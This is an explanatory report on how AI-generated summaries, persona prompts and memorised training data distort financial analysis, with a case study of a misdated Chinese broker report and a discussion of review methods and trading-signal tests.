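A memo could still mislead even if a checker removed all its false claims. Home Depot's sales did rise 14.1%, but that figure gives the wrong impression if the memo leaves out the extra week. A person might look up the missing detail, but the next reader is often another model, because long filings are expensive to process and agents tend to summarise them first and work from the summary.

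In June 2026, a team that included researchers from JP Morgan, BlackRock and State Street measured how often summarising a company's documents changes the investment verdict on it. Klement (2026), an investment strategist, describes the experiment in *Flippin' heck*. The team used documents for the first three quarters of 2025 from the S&P 100, a list of 100 large American companies. The documents were 300 management's discussion and analysis (MD&A) sections, where managers explain the results in a filing, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, where managers answer analysts' questions.

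A model compressed each document into 20 bullet points with one fact each. Two small models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the full text or the bullets. They gave probabilities that the share's return over the next quarter would be bearish (below −5%), neutral (between −5% and +5%) or bullish (above +5%). They had to ignore the share price and anything else they knew about the company.

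### Two measures of a changed verdict

The flip rate is the share of documents for which the most probable verdict changes when the model reads the summary instead of the full text. Total variation distance measures how far the probabilities move. To calculate it, add up the changes in the three probabilities, ignoring their signs, and divide by two. For example:

- Full text: 0.1 bearish, 0.3 neutral, 0.6 bullish
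- Summary: 0.3 bearish, 0.5 neutral, 0.2 bullish
- Distance: (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4

Here 0.4 of the probability has moved away from bullish, and the verdict flips from bullish to neutral.

The two measures don't always match. If the probabilities go from (0.32, 0.33, 0.35) to (0.32, 0.35, 0.33), the verdict changes even though the distance is only 0.02. If they go from (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) to (0.15, 0.30, 0.55), the distance is 0.35, but the verdict is still bullish.

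When the two judging models read a plain summary instead of the full text, their verdicts flipped for an average of 31.5% of the 300 MD&A sections and 24.9% of the earnings calls. Some of these flips are noise, because a model can give two different verdicts on the same text. When the models reread the full text, 7.0% of verdicts flipped for MD&A sections and 5.7% for earnings calls.

Klement reports that verdicts changed on rereading about 11% and 9% of the time for Gemini alone, so Claude's rates must have been only about 3% and 2%. Yet after a plain summary, Claude's verdicts on MD&A changed almost as often as Gemini's (29.9% against 33.0%), so nearly all of those changes in Claude's verdicts must come from the summary.

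Klement overstates the result by describing the flips as going "from buy to sell or sell to buy". The flip rate also counts changes to and from neutral, so many flips may be closer to a change from "hold" to "buy". The models' verdicts weren't full recommendations either, since they couldn't take into account whether the share was already expensive.

### Facts without their caveats

To find out what the summaries lost, the team had a model split the MD&A sections into single facts and sort them into three groups. Headline facts, such as a rise in revenue, point directly to a verdict. Context facts, such as a comparison, a cause or a caveat, affect how much weight a headline fact deserves. The third group is boilerplate. In Home Depot's case, the 14.1% rise would be a headline fact and the extra week a context fact.

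The share of context facts fell from 25% in the original text to 9% in the summaries. In a list of 20 bullets, that means about two context facts instead of five. The plain prompt probably contributes to this drop because it calls for the most material facts and limits each bullet to one, so a caveat can't share a bullet with the figure it qualifies and may be left out as less material.

The definition of a context fact is slightly circular, because the labelling model classified facts by whether removing them would change how a reader interprets a headline. The team therefore also tested the effect directly, by restoring some of the omitted facts to summaries that had flipped the verdict. Restoring context facts brought back the original verdict more often than restoring boilerplate or randomly chosen facts, so the missing caveats caused at least some of the flips.

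The team varied the length of the summaries from 5 to 40 bullets on a sample of 150 documents. With longer summaries, the probabilities moved closer to those for the full text, especially between 20 and 40 bullets, but the flip rate stayed well above the rereading rate.

### Tilts specific to one model

The verdict also depends on which model writes the summary. When four models summarised the same documents, summaries from any two of them led to the same verdict only about 75% of the time. The verdict can vary even when the same text is read again, which explains part of the disagreement but probably not most of it.

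A model's own investment biases may affect its summaries. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave models hypothetical investment cases with balanced and unbalanced arguments. Each model had its own biases on sectors, company size and shares with recent gains, and often kept its first judgement despite evidence against it. A model with such a bias could pass it on through the facts it includes in a summary, without writing anything false. An analyst who always uses the same model would have trouble noticing the bias, because every summary would share it.

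### Better prompts and competing summaries

The team first tried a better prompt, which told the summarising model that another model would use the bullets to reach a verdict and that each number should keep the comparison that gives it meaning. The flip rate fell to about 21% for MD&A and 22% for earnings calls. The improvement on MD&A was clear for both judging models, but the smaller improvement on earnings calls could be due to chance. This fits the evidence on caveats, since plain summaries dropped far more context from MD&A than from the calls.

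But the better prompt doesn't always preserve the caveats. On one earnings call, managers of the defence company Lockheed Martin said the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, was still fluid and that they couldn't yet put a number on it. They also warned that, even after recent charges on older helicopter and missile programmes, they couldn't rule out further problems. With the better prompt, the summary from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini described munitions and Golden Dome as "the main new upside" and left out the warning. DeepSeek V4 Flash's summary kept both caveats. Gemini's verdict was neutral on the full transcript and on DeepSeek's summary, but bullish on GPT's.

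A claim checker like the one Gong and colleagues built would have trouble with GPT's sentence, because it contains no number to compare and managers did present Golden Dome as an opportunity.

In the second remedy, an agent chooses between two summaries, one written by GPT-5.4 mini and the other by DeepSeek V4 Flash, both using the better prompt. The agent looks for points on which the summaries differ, searches the original for the relevant passages, makes at least four checks, and chooses the summary that overstates less. If they overstate about equally, it chooses the one that covers more of the important material. The agent never sees the verdicts. In the Lockheed case, it chose DeepSeek's summary.

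| What the judging model read | Flips, MD&A | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, read again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Winner of two audited summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Summary from the better prompt | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Several models' summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Summary written in chunks | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Text shortened by deleting words (two methods) | 43–50% | 41–60% |

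The audit's advantage over the better prompt alone is small enough to be due to chance, and on MD&A most of the improvement comes from the prompt. On earnings calls, the audit beat a random choice between the two summaries by 3.7 points with Gemini as the judge. The agent has to choose one summary without editing it, so it can't restore a caveat that both have dropped. With the audit, about one verdict in five still flips.

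The better prompt is also written for this test. It asks the model to preserve the direction of a bearish, neutral or bullish verdict, which is what the flip rate measures. A lender assessing whether the company can repay its debts might need different caveats.

### Is the verdict on the full text right?

A summary that flips the verdict does not necessarily make it worse, because the verdict is compared with a small model's reading of the full text, which may itself be wrong. When the team tried its methods in a commercial forecasting product, audited summaries predicted returns slightly better than the full documents, though plain summaries did worse.

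One reason to doubt the full-text verdict is that models can find a fact in a long document and still give it no weight. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) wrote a paragraph about a specific risk for each of 12 American companies, such as a loan condition the company was close to breaching. They inserted the paragraph into a short extract from the company's annual report and asked a model whether to buy or sell. Then they replaced the paragraph with neutral text of the same length and asked again. The difference between the two answers measures how much the risk influenced the verdict.

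Liu and Liu then surrounded the extract with unrelated accounting and legal prose. This added no information about the company, so the risk should have affected the verdict just as much. With Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, the paragraph about the risk raised the probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points in a 2,000-token document. In a 128,000-token document, it raised it by 0.4 points, no more than an irrelevant paragraph did. Yet when they asked directly about the risk, the model gave the right facts for all 12 companies at every length.

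The same thing seems to happen with risks that companies disclosed themselves. Liu and Liu removed one such disclosure from each of 20 real annual reports and compared the verdicts. For Qwen3.5 27B, a larger model from the same family, the disclosure changed the probability of selling by an average of 3.7 points in a short excerpt, though the uncertainty range includes zero. In the complete report, the change was 0.0 points, although the model could state the disclosed facts in all 20 cases.

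These results are preliminary, and stronger models do better. On the constructed documents, the 27B model's response fell from 10.5 points to 3.4 at full length, so it still responded. Qwen3.8-max, a commercial model, raised its estimate of the chance of default by 6.1 points in the short documents and 3.2 in the long ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The response of the best current models may shrink even less.

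If a model ignores a loan condition on page 80 of a filing, a summary that includes it could change the verdict for the better, so the 31.5% is not an error rate. But the summary can only help in this way if it includes the risk, and generic summaries often don't. When Liu and Liu had Qwen3.5 9B take notes on each part of a document and decide from the notes, the notes left out the risk paragraph in all 24 short cases and in 21 of the 24 long ones. The model had filled its limited space with revenue, expenses and cash from the start of each part.

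Asking about the specific risk worked much better. Liu and Liu first asked the model what the filing said about that risk, then placed its answer just before the investment question and left the full filing available. At 128,000 tokens, the risk then raised the probability of selling by 8.5 points. Repeating the original paragraph word for word in the same place raised it by only 1.3 points. Giving Qwen3.8-max more time to reason didn't restore the risk's influence either.

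This method requires someone to know which risk to ask about, and an investor who already knows that a loan condition is at risk of being breached has done much of the analysis. The method may also overcorrect, since the 8.5 points are more than twice the paragraph's effect in the short document, but there is no independent measure of how much weight the risk deserves.

An often-cited argument for summaries no longer has evidence behind it. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) reported in *Bloated Disclosures* that ChatGPT's summaries of company disclosures explained share-price reactions better than the originals did. They withdrew the paper in October 2025 after one of them could not replicate key results.

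All these verdicts come from models, and people may react differently to the same summary. In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (2025), human investors sold markedly less when they used market digests written by a model, possibly because the digests emphasised good news. Experts may not correct for this emphasis. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) cites earlier research in which experts accepted models' suggestions with little revision.

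### The same filing read by a short-seller

A verdict can also change when the evidence stays the same. Many users tell an assistant what kind of investor they are, or ask it to act as one. A retired person and a hedge fund may have good reasons to treat the same share differently, so the type of investor should affect the assistant's advice but not its account of what a filing contains.

In September 2026, researchers tested this with 12 models and 3,575 annual and quarterly reports. For each report, the model gave two scores between −1 and +1. The instructions said that the evidence score must reflect what a neutral analyst would conclude and must not depend on the user. The personalised score could take the user into account.

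The researchers compared three set-ups. In the first, the model played a role, such as a short-seller, who profits when a share falls, and the role influenced which passages it retrieved from the filing. In the second, it received the same passages whatever role it played. In the third, it was a neutral analyst with those same passages, and a similar outlook appeared only in a description of the user. The table shows how far the evidence score of one model, DeepSeek V3.1, moved from its neutral baseline.

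| Outlook | Role chooses passages | Role, same passages | User profile, same passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-seller | 0.23 lower | 0.20 lower | moved by 0.05 |
| Risk manager | 0.30 lower | 0.27 lower | moved by 0.06 |
| Investor who only buys shares | 0.20 higher | 0.14 higher | moved by 0.01 |

When the passages were the same for all nine roles, the average gap between the highest and lowest evidence scores for the same filing fell by only a quarter, from 0.59 to 0.44. This suggests that the roles mainly changed how the model interpreted the evidence.

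Coca-Cola's quarterly report from October 2023 produced the widest gap between the short-seller and the buyer of all 3,575 filings. The company had $15.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, but also a tax dispute that could cost it $5.6 billion for 2007 to 2009 alone. DeepSeek was given the same eight passages in both roles. As the buyer, it scored the evidence at +0.20, stressed the cash and recommended buying. As the short-seller, it scored the evidence at −0.30, stressed the tax dispute and recommended selling.

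The opposite recommendations are defensible because the model was allowed to tailor them, but the difference in evidence scores is a problem. A neutral analyst also scored the filing at +0.20, so on this measure only the short-seller's reading shifted. When each role chose its own passages, the gap between the two evidence scores widened from 0.50 to 1.20. For this filing, unlike most, the choice of passages mattered more than the role's interpretation. The short-seller's search ranked the passage about the cash ninth, and the model received only the first eight.

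The models' stated confidence gives no warning of this. It was usually between 0.7 and 0.8, whichever role the model played.

Describing the user instead of assigning the model a role made a large difference. With the user profiles, DeepSeek's evidence scores for Coca-Cola stayed between +0.10 and +0.20, and it recommended holding the share each time. The role descriptions were also more forceful, which may explain part of the difference. The short-seller role included an instruction to look for hidden liabilities, while the matching profile described a user who gives them a lot of weight. Still, a firm can easily adopt this approach by telling its assistant "the user is worried about losses" instead of "you are a risk manager".

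Each model has to be tested for how well it keeps the two scores apart. The researchers measured how much of a profile's effect ended up in the evidence score, where 0 means none and 0.5 means the model didn't separate the scores at all. The averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.37, and larger models weren't reliably better. gpt-oss-120b, one of the larger models tested, had one of the worst averages, at 0.34.

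For DeepSeek, the effect remaining after both fixes was two to four times as large for companies worth under $10 billion as for those worth over $50 billion. The researchers suggest that models rely more on the user's outlook when a filing is less standardised or the company less familiar. Smaller companies tend to have fewer analysts covering them, so an investor has fewer other opinions to compare with the assistant's reading.

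## A broker's report with a misdated policy meeting, and the limits of human review

Most of the errors described so far come from tests, where nobody was going to invest based on the answers. In June 2026, a similar error turned up in a report that Founder Securities, a Chinese broker, had published under the names of two licensed analysts. Commentators soon blamed AI, though nobody has shown that the analysts used it. Either way, nobody at Founder caught the error before publication.

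### A housing policy from two years earlier

Founder published the report, a weekly review of the property sector, on 9 June. According to its summary, the State Council, China's cabinet, had met on 7 June 2026 and told officials to carry out existing housing policies and prepare new measures to reduce the stock of unsold homes. A later section quoted the decisions at length.

No such meeting took place on the date given in the broker's report. Economic Information Daily's *AI Hallucination Causes a Research Report Blunder* (2026, in Chinese) reports that the nearest one was on 5 June and had nothing to do with property. The decisions came from a meeting on 7 June 2024, so the broker's report had the right day and month but the wrong year. In *Old News Mistaken for New Policy* (2026, in Chinese), the 21st Century Business Herald compared the long quotation with the government's 2024 text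 and found that they matched exactly.

The year matters to investors because news of government support from two days ago might move property developers' shares, whereas the market has had two years to absorb a decision from 2024. The report's title opens with the claim that central and local policies are taking effect, so the meeting seems to have been part of the main argument. The newspapers warn that such mistakes can mislead investors, but they don't identify anyone who traded on this one.

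The China Securities Journal wrote about the error on 15 June, six days after the broker's report was published, and at least three other outlets followed the next day, according to a China Economic Net roundup, *Research Report's "Time Travel" Blunder* (2026, in Chinese). By 17 June the report had disappeared from Wind and iFinD, two data terminals widely used in China. The latest weekly report on Wind by the same two analysts was then from 2 June.

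The 21st Century Business Herald sent Founder questions on 16 June and had no answer when it published its article the next day. No reply from the firm, penalty for the report or confirmation of AI use appears to have become public since. The chair of China's securities regulator said on 17 June that guidance on AI in capital markets would come in due course, but did not mention Founder. In November he was still calling for research into who is responsible when AI is involved, according to TMTPost's report on his speech (2026, in Chinese).

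### Did a model make the mistake?

The argument that AI was used rests on the kind of error. People in the industry told reporters that copying a passage in full but giving it the wrong date is typical of language models. ChiNext Observer's *Analysts Use AI to Write a Report and Make a Big Blunder* (2026, in Chinese) adds that analysts who follow property policy could hardly have been so wrong about a cabinet meeting. It is also plausible that the broker's analysts had access to a model, since Securities Daily's *AI Moves Faster into Capital Markets* (2026, in Chinese) counts at least 20 Chinese brokers that had installed or connected to DeepSeek or similar models by July 2026.

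Guancha's headline (2026, in Chinese) says AI wrote the report, but the article gives no evidence for this. Economic Information Daily says the cause hasn't been established.

ChiNext Observer also found nearly the same passage on self-published web pages, which dated the meeting to 6 June 2026. A model may have read one of these pages, or another like it, and repeated the mistake. The claim would then be grounded in a source, so a check for hallucinations would miss it. Or a model may have found the 2024 text and added the current year itself, which would be a hallucination. A person could also have copied the passage from an inaccurate web page, or searched for news from 7 June and overlooked the year.

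Two analysts signed the report, so either they read the sentence and saw nothing wrong with it, or they didn't read it closely. That weakens the argument that an analyst couldn't have made this mistake.

ChiNext Observer gives a reason they might not have. Weekly reports follow a template and have to come out quickly, so analysts often don't trace each policy statement to its source. Reviewers tend to pass statements that sound right, as this one did because the government had written it.

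Founder's research department had also grown quickly. In June 2026 it had 91 analysts, 33 of whom had registered in the past year, while its commission income had fallen for three years in a row. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, suggests that the firm may have rewarded the number of reports over their quality, leaving analysts no time to check basic facts. That is a guess, but the firm had problems with reviews before AI could have caused them. In January 2020 the regulator's local office published a finding that a Founder analyst had posted a report in a client chat group without compliance review.

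### Ten checks out of fifty

Suppose a report contains 50 claims, one of them is wrong, and a reviewer picks ten at random to compare with the sources. The chance that the wrong claim is among the ten is 10/50, or 20%. If there are two wrong claims, it is easiest to work out the chance of missing both. The first has 40 chances in 50 of being among the unchecked claims, and the second then has 39 in 49:

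- Chance of missing both: 40/50 × 39/49 = 64%
- Chance of finding at least one: 100% − 64% = 36%

More checks help, but a single error is hard to find without checking nearly everything.

| Claims checked, out of 50 | Chance of finding the only wrong claim | Chance of finding at least one of two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 36% |
| 25 | 50% | 76% |
| 40 | 80% | 96% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

The Founder report gave the false date in at least two places, the summary and the policy section. If the report had 50 claims, ten random checks would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of catching the false date. These figures also assume that a reviewer who checks a wrong claim always recognises the error. If reviewers recognise only four in five errors, the 20% chance falls to 16%.

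Reviewers can instead check the claims that the conclusion depends on. One way to identify them is to ask whether the conclusion would change if a given claim were false. Founder's message about new policy would have been much weaker if the State Council had not just met about housing, so the claim that it had just met is one to check.

Choosing claims this way changes which errors the reviewer misses, but it doesn't necessarily find more errors. If the conclusion depends on ten of the 50 claims and the single wrong claim is equally likely to be any of the 50, checking those ten has a 20% chance of finding it, the same as checking ten at random. But ten random checks have an 80% chance of missing a false claim that undermines the whole report. If the reviewer checks the ten important claims instead, the errors that remain are in less important places, such as a slightly wrong ratio in a table.

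A stricter rule is to check every date and figure as well. This would certainly have included the meeting Founder misdated, but in financial writing it covers most of the text. In Codex's memo on Home Depot, 36 of the 47 claims contained a fact to check. Checking them at three minutes each would take an hour and 48 minutes, and a memo of this kind costs about $1.50 to generate. Checking could therefore take up much of the time an assistant saves in drafting. To keep that saving, a firm has to let software do some of the checks or leave them undone.

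Random checks are still useful for estimating the share of claims that are wrong across a batch of reports. If a firm checks ten random claims in each of 100 reports and finds 15 errors, the error rate is about 1.5%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 2.5%. The range is wider if errors cluster in a few reports, as Codex's did. A firm that checks only the important claims can't estimate the overall rate this way, because those claims may be easier or harder to get right than the rest.

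### How reading the draft affects the reviewer

Many reviewers check a draft against what they remember, especially if they know the subject well. That works only if reading the draft doesn't change what they remember. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested whether an AI-generated summary can change people's memories. Participants watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian, later read either an accurate or a misleading summary of it, and then took a test on what they had seen.

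People who had read an accurate summary remembered the event correctly 84% of the time, compared with 45% for those who had read a misleading one, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). The 39-point gap is large for people who had watched the event themselves, though it may overstate the damage because an accurate summary could also have refreshed some people's memories. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment with a similar result. Users formed more false memories and recalled less of the correct information when a chatbot slipped small falsehoods into a conversation.

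This weakens the case for reviewing from memory. Morgan Stanley's advisers, for example, review Debrief's notes on their own client meetings. If the notes say that a client wants to retire at 60 when the client said 65, an adviser may come to remember 60. Advisers can avoid this by checking the recording before they act on anything in the notes.

Sim and colleagues also asked AI systems to summarize such videos, and most of the summaries left out the most important event. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of 20 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Leaving out Home Depot's extra week was the same kind of omission. A reviewer who checks a draft claim by claim won't find such an omission, because the draft contains no claim about the missing fact.

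A line at the top of a draft warning the analyst that AI can make mistakes may not help much. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had both AI summaries and user reviews to go on. They said they trusted the reviews more, and sided with them when the two conflicted. But the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they ranked it that way, and it often swayed people who had marked it as unhelpful. Participants were already sceptical, but they didn't notice the influence.

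These experiments don't show how strong the effect would be on an analyst who has a company's accounts open. The analyst can check the original document, which the participants in the memory test couldn't do. Analysts also have a professional reputation to protect, which should encourage more care than a psychology experiment does.

Even careful checking against sources is fallible. Hu and colleagues' financial experts, who had search tools, averaged only 75% on the global questions. In *AgenticFinBench*, experts who judged the same claims disagreed on roughly one in twelve. If a reviewer wrongly rejected 8% of the correct claims in a 50-claim memo with one error, the reviewer would raise about four false alarms alongside the real one. Each would take time to resolve, and a hurried analyst might change a correct figure.

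### Links, recalculation and logs

After the Founder report, Tian proposed three rules, which Economic Information Daily published. Brokers should attach a link to the original source of every policy statement and figure. A model should not directly supply high-risk details such as policy dates and core data, and a person should check them again. Finally, brokers should keep a record of what AI changed and which employee was using it.

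Each kind of check catches different errors. The table applies four of them to the Founder report and to two errors from earlier tests: Kimi's claim that Pop Mart's shares had gained 16.6%, and the Home Depot memo's failure to mention the extra week.

| Check | Founder's misdated meeting | Pop Mart's false gain | Home Depot's missing week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source links | Only if the link leads to the government's page | Yes, if someone compares the figures | No, because there is no claim to link |
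| Automated recalculation | No | Yes | No |
| Logs | Show where the date came from | Show the prices the agent had retrieved | Show which documents the agent opened |
| A person reading the original | Yes | Yes, if they get as far as the 111th claim | Yes, if they read beyond the headline figures |

A link saves the reader a search, but the quality of the source matters. If Founder's analysts had linked the statement to one of the self-published pages, a reader who clicked would have found what looked like confirmation. Tian's rule addresses this problem because it calls for the original source. For a cabinet decision, that is the government's website, which shows the 2024 date beside the text.

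A second model that checks claims by searching the web could make the same mistake as a careless reader, particularly if several pages have copied the error from the same source and so are no better evidence than one page.

Automated recalculation repeats the sums in a draft and flags any result that doesn't match. A program can do this for all 50 claims, and its accuracy doesn't drop with repetition. But it can't detect inputs that are wrong or don't suit the question. The claim that Home Depot's sales rose 14.1% passes because the division is correct, and so does a comparison of a fund's price return with an index's total return.

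Software could have caught Founder's error in other ways. The long quotation matched the government's text exactly, so a program could have searched the official website for it, found the 2024 page and flagged the different year. The shorter version in the summary would have been harder to match because the wording had changed. A program could also look up each meeting in an official list, if somebody keeps the list up to date.

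Logs are mostly useful after publication. With a full record of the searches and drafts behind the report, Founder could have found out within minutes whether a model supplied the date and which page it came from. It would then have known whether to block a bad source, change the assistant's instructions or talk to an analyst. A log can also help before publication if the reviewer uses it to find unsourced claims, but the *AgenticFinBench* results show that missing support is a much stronger warning sign with some systems than with others. If an analyst pastes in text from a chatbot on a private phone, the firm's log won't contain the chatbot exchange.

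Tian's second rule is harder to apply. It would have made someone at Founder look at the date, which might have caught the error, but that person could have taken the same wrong date from the same web page. "Core data" could also mean almost every number in a report, in which case the rule amounts to banning models from writing about figures.

### One broker's rules

The head of quantitative research at another Chinese broker described the firm's safeguards to the 21st Century Business Herald. Analysts form their own views and ratings, and a model may not generate investment advice. Analysts check all AI-assisted material themselves, compare data with the original source and add a source to each factual statement. The model mainly organises public information, while analysts take financial data and valuations directly from professional terminals. AI-assisted reports go through the same review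 as any other.

The second rule would have caught Founder's error if the analysts followed it. But it requires them to check all 50 claims, and the broker doesn't say how long that takes or how it knows that they do it.

Under the third rule, organising public information is a relatively safe use of AI. If a model caused Founder's mistake, it was doing this kind of work. A wrong date in a summary of government policy can mislead an investor about what will happen next, even though the summary contains no forecast or valuation.

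Reviewers learn to look for the mistakes that people make, so the same review may not suit a report drafted by a model. An experienced editor knows that a tired analyst may type a figure from the wrong column, but probably assumes that a property specialist knows whether the cabinet discussed housing last week. That assumption isn't safe with a model's draft, so the review also needs to cover facts that a human author would almost certainly have got right.

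### Starting with the source

The evidence on memory and influence suggests that reviewers should look at the sources before they read the draft. For a weekly property report, a reviewer could open the government's website and write down the week's meetings and what they covered. Founder's reviewer would have had a list with a meeting on 5 June and nothing about housing. The false claim would then have contradicted a written record instead of a vague memory of the week's news.

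The same list helps reviewers catch omissions. A reviewer who has read the first page of Home Depot's earnings release knows that comparable sales rose 0.8%, and will notice if a memo says the figure wasn't disclosed. This check takes perhaps ten minutes per report and works best when the reviewer knows in advance what matters. It is less useful for an unfamiliar company, whose most important fact may be in a footnote on page 80.

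After that, software can recalculate the figures, compare quotations and dates with official sources, and flag claims that have no source. The reviewer checks every claim the conclusion depends on against the original document, then checks a few of the remaining claims at random so that the firm can see whether the error rate is changing.

A second reviewer adds less than one might expect, because two people who read the same fluent draft are likely to overlook the same things, and each may assume that the other has checked the dates. If each misses 30% of errors, both will miss 9% if their misses are independent, but more if they tend to overlook the same errors. Founder's report had two signatures. Dividing the job would probably work better, with one person responsible for dates and sources and the other for whether the conclusion follows.

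Firms can also test their reviewers by planting errors in drafts and counting how many they find. Suppose reviewers find 13 of 20 planted errors, or 65%, and also find 26 genuine errors in the same drafts. If the genuine errors are about as hard to spot, there were around 40 of them, and about 14 got through. For the test to work, the planted errors have to resemble real ones, so some should be otherwise accurate statements with the wrong year. Firms also have to remove all the planted errors before publication.

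## Whether generated trading signals predict returns

Even an accurate, carefully reviewed analysis can be useless for trading. If a company reports record profits that investors already expected, its share price may not move. In *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, Koijen and Levy (2026) used software to improve a model's instructions by trial and error until the model got better at judging how shares react to earnings calls. The main rule this process produced was to assume that good news is already priced in.

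To test whether a model's output is worth trading on, researchers turn it into a signal, such as a score or a decision to buy, and compare it with the share's later return. They usually subtract the market's return from the share's, because most shares rise in a rising market. A share that gains 5% while the market gains 4% has an abnormal return of one percentage point. Alpha is what remains after also subtracting the return due to general tilts, for example towards small companies or shares that have recently done well.

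### Trades around earnings and bad news

Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested agents at two moments when a trader might still gain: before earnings announcements, whose dates companies publish in advance, and after bad news, in case the market overreacted. The test covered 56 large American companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026 up to early November. It used five small or mid-sized models, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would perform.

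Before each of 598 announcements, the main agent received headlines, prices, the results of competitors that had already reported, and data on short selling. It could buy the share, sell it short or stay out. Each position lasted two trading days, ending at the close of the day the market reacted. Wang charged 5 basis points for each purchase or sale and measured returns against the S&P 500.

The simplest strategy Wang compared with the agents was to buy before every announcement. Another used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating a probability, with the same numbers the agents received but no text. Wang also tested rules that followed the share's recent trend or competitors' share prices, and a model that read only the headlines.

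Each agent made every decision twice, once with the company's name and once without it. The table gives average returns per announcement in basis points, counting a declined trade as zero. The 95% ranges in brackets follow from Wang's t-values (the average divided by its standard error).

| Strategy | Company named | Company hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.2 (1 to 32) | −1.2 (−18 to 16) |
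| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.7 (−9 to 36) | 10.9 (−13 to 35) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.7 (−2 to 21) | 8.8 (−2 to 20) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.7 (0.4 to 11) | 1.6 (−5 to 8) |
| Always buy | 18.1 (−23 to 59) | Same |
| Logistic regression | 22.1 (−17 to 61) | Same |

No agent beat the comparison strategies by more than chance could explain. The agents mostly bought, and Llama bought before at least 589 of the 598 announcements. Always buying earned 71.2 basis points per announcement in 2020 and 4.1 in 2022, but lost 32.6 in 2026. An agent that nearly always buys will therefore look skilled or unskilled depending on the year.

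Wang's second test used 409 days on which a share fell at least 3% after bad news. An agent could buy the next morning and hold for 20 trading days. Buying after every drop beat the average of the 56 shares by 0.94 percentage points, or 0.84 after costs. However, most of that gain came from 2020, and the alpha wasn't distinguishable from zero.

The models' assessments that the market had overreacted didn't reliably predict a rebound. Gemini rated 368 of the 385 price falls it assessed (96%) as larger than the news justified, and its purchases after those falls earned about the same as buying after all 385. Some other agents bought after a smaller share of falls, but their picks weren't reliably better.

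### How a model can know the future

Look-ahead bias arises when a test of past decisions uses information that nobody had at the time. Suppose a researcher uses news from 2022 to test a model whose training data run to the end of 2023 and include a 2023 article about a retailer whose shares had collapsed. The researcher gives the model a cheerful 2022 headline about that retailer and asks whether the share price will rise. The model associates the retailer's name with the collapse, so its answer is no, and the test counts this as a successful forecast.

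An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 headlines contain no useful information, and the share rises 2% after half of them and falls 2% after the rest. The rule is to buy when the model predicts a rise and sell short when it predicts a fall, at a cost of 0.1% per trade.

| | Headlines from 2022 | Headlines from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes the model remembers | 20 | 0 |
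| Correct guesses among the rest | 40 of 80 | 50 of 100 |
| Right and wrong in total | 60 and 40 | 50 and 50 |
| Average return before costs | 0.4% | 0% |
| Average return after costs | 0.3% | −0.1% |

The rule has no predictive value in either year, but someone who put all their money into one such trade a day would double it in a year at the 2022 success rate and lose about a quarter of it at the 2024 rate.

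Language models can remember how share prices moved in the past. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with the 53% it would have scored by always giving the more common direction.

Look-ahead bias can also come from the data. If a company publishes good news at 16:05, after the market closes at 16:00, a test that matches news to prices by date may let the agent buy at that day's close. The companion study tested a simple rule that bought a stock for one day after a good earnings headline and sold it short after a bad one. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when headlines were matched to prices by date, but lost 6.7 when it had to wait for publication and trade at the next open.

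### Before and after the training data end

In the earnings test, Gemini's profit came from announcements before its training cut-off, the date its training data end. It earned 32.6 basis points per announcement on these when it saw the company's name and 1.4 when the name was hidden. After the cut-off, it lost 25.5 basis points per announcement when it saw the name.

Buying before earnings generally did badly in 2026, so the loss alone doesn't prove that the earlier profit came from memory. The comparison between named and hidden runs is stronger evidence, because both cover the same announcements. Showing the name raised alpha by 30.3 basis points before the cut-off (16.5 to 46.2) and lowered it by 22.0 after it (−44.9 to 0.2). Instructing the agents not to use anything they remembered about later events evidently wasn't enough. The other models showed no such pattern.

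Wang also tested GPT-5.6 Luna with only the share's ticker symbol and the dates. It predicted the direction correctly for 59.2% of announcements before its cut-off and 53.3% after it. That drop could be chance, since only 137 announcements came after the cut-off. Over the whole sample, the model was correct 57.9% of the time with no information about the company's results, which was better than any agent did after reading the headlines and data.

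### What each remedy leaves open

The most direct remedy is to test only on events after the cut-off, but this leaves little data. Wang had 75 announcements from July 2026 onwards, when all five models were past their cut-offs. A model would have needed to call more than 62.7% of them correctly to show skill in predicting direction. One of 34 agent versions made a clearly positive return, about as many as chance would produce. Wang found no reliable profit, but the test could easily have missed a gain of a few basis points. The cut-off date usually comes from the vendor's own statement, and each new model needs a new test period.

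Masking names and dates allows a longer test, but a model may still recognise a company from its figures, or the spring of 2020 from a market that lost a third of its value in 23 trading days. Masking also hides things a trader could legitimately know, such as what the company sells. After bad news, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose better shares when it saw their names, even in tests on data from after its training cut-off, when it could not have remembered the outcome.

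Another approach is to train models only on text from before a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares portfolios built from such models' scores with portfolios from models that had read later text. The *DatedGPT* models' average return was 28.3 basis points without the later text and 33.0 with it, so most of the measured return did not come from look-ahead. The bias was proportionally larger for one other model, whose average return rose from 5.9 to 9.7 basis points.

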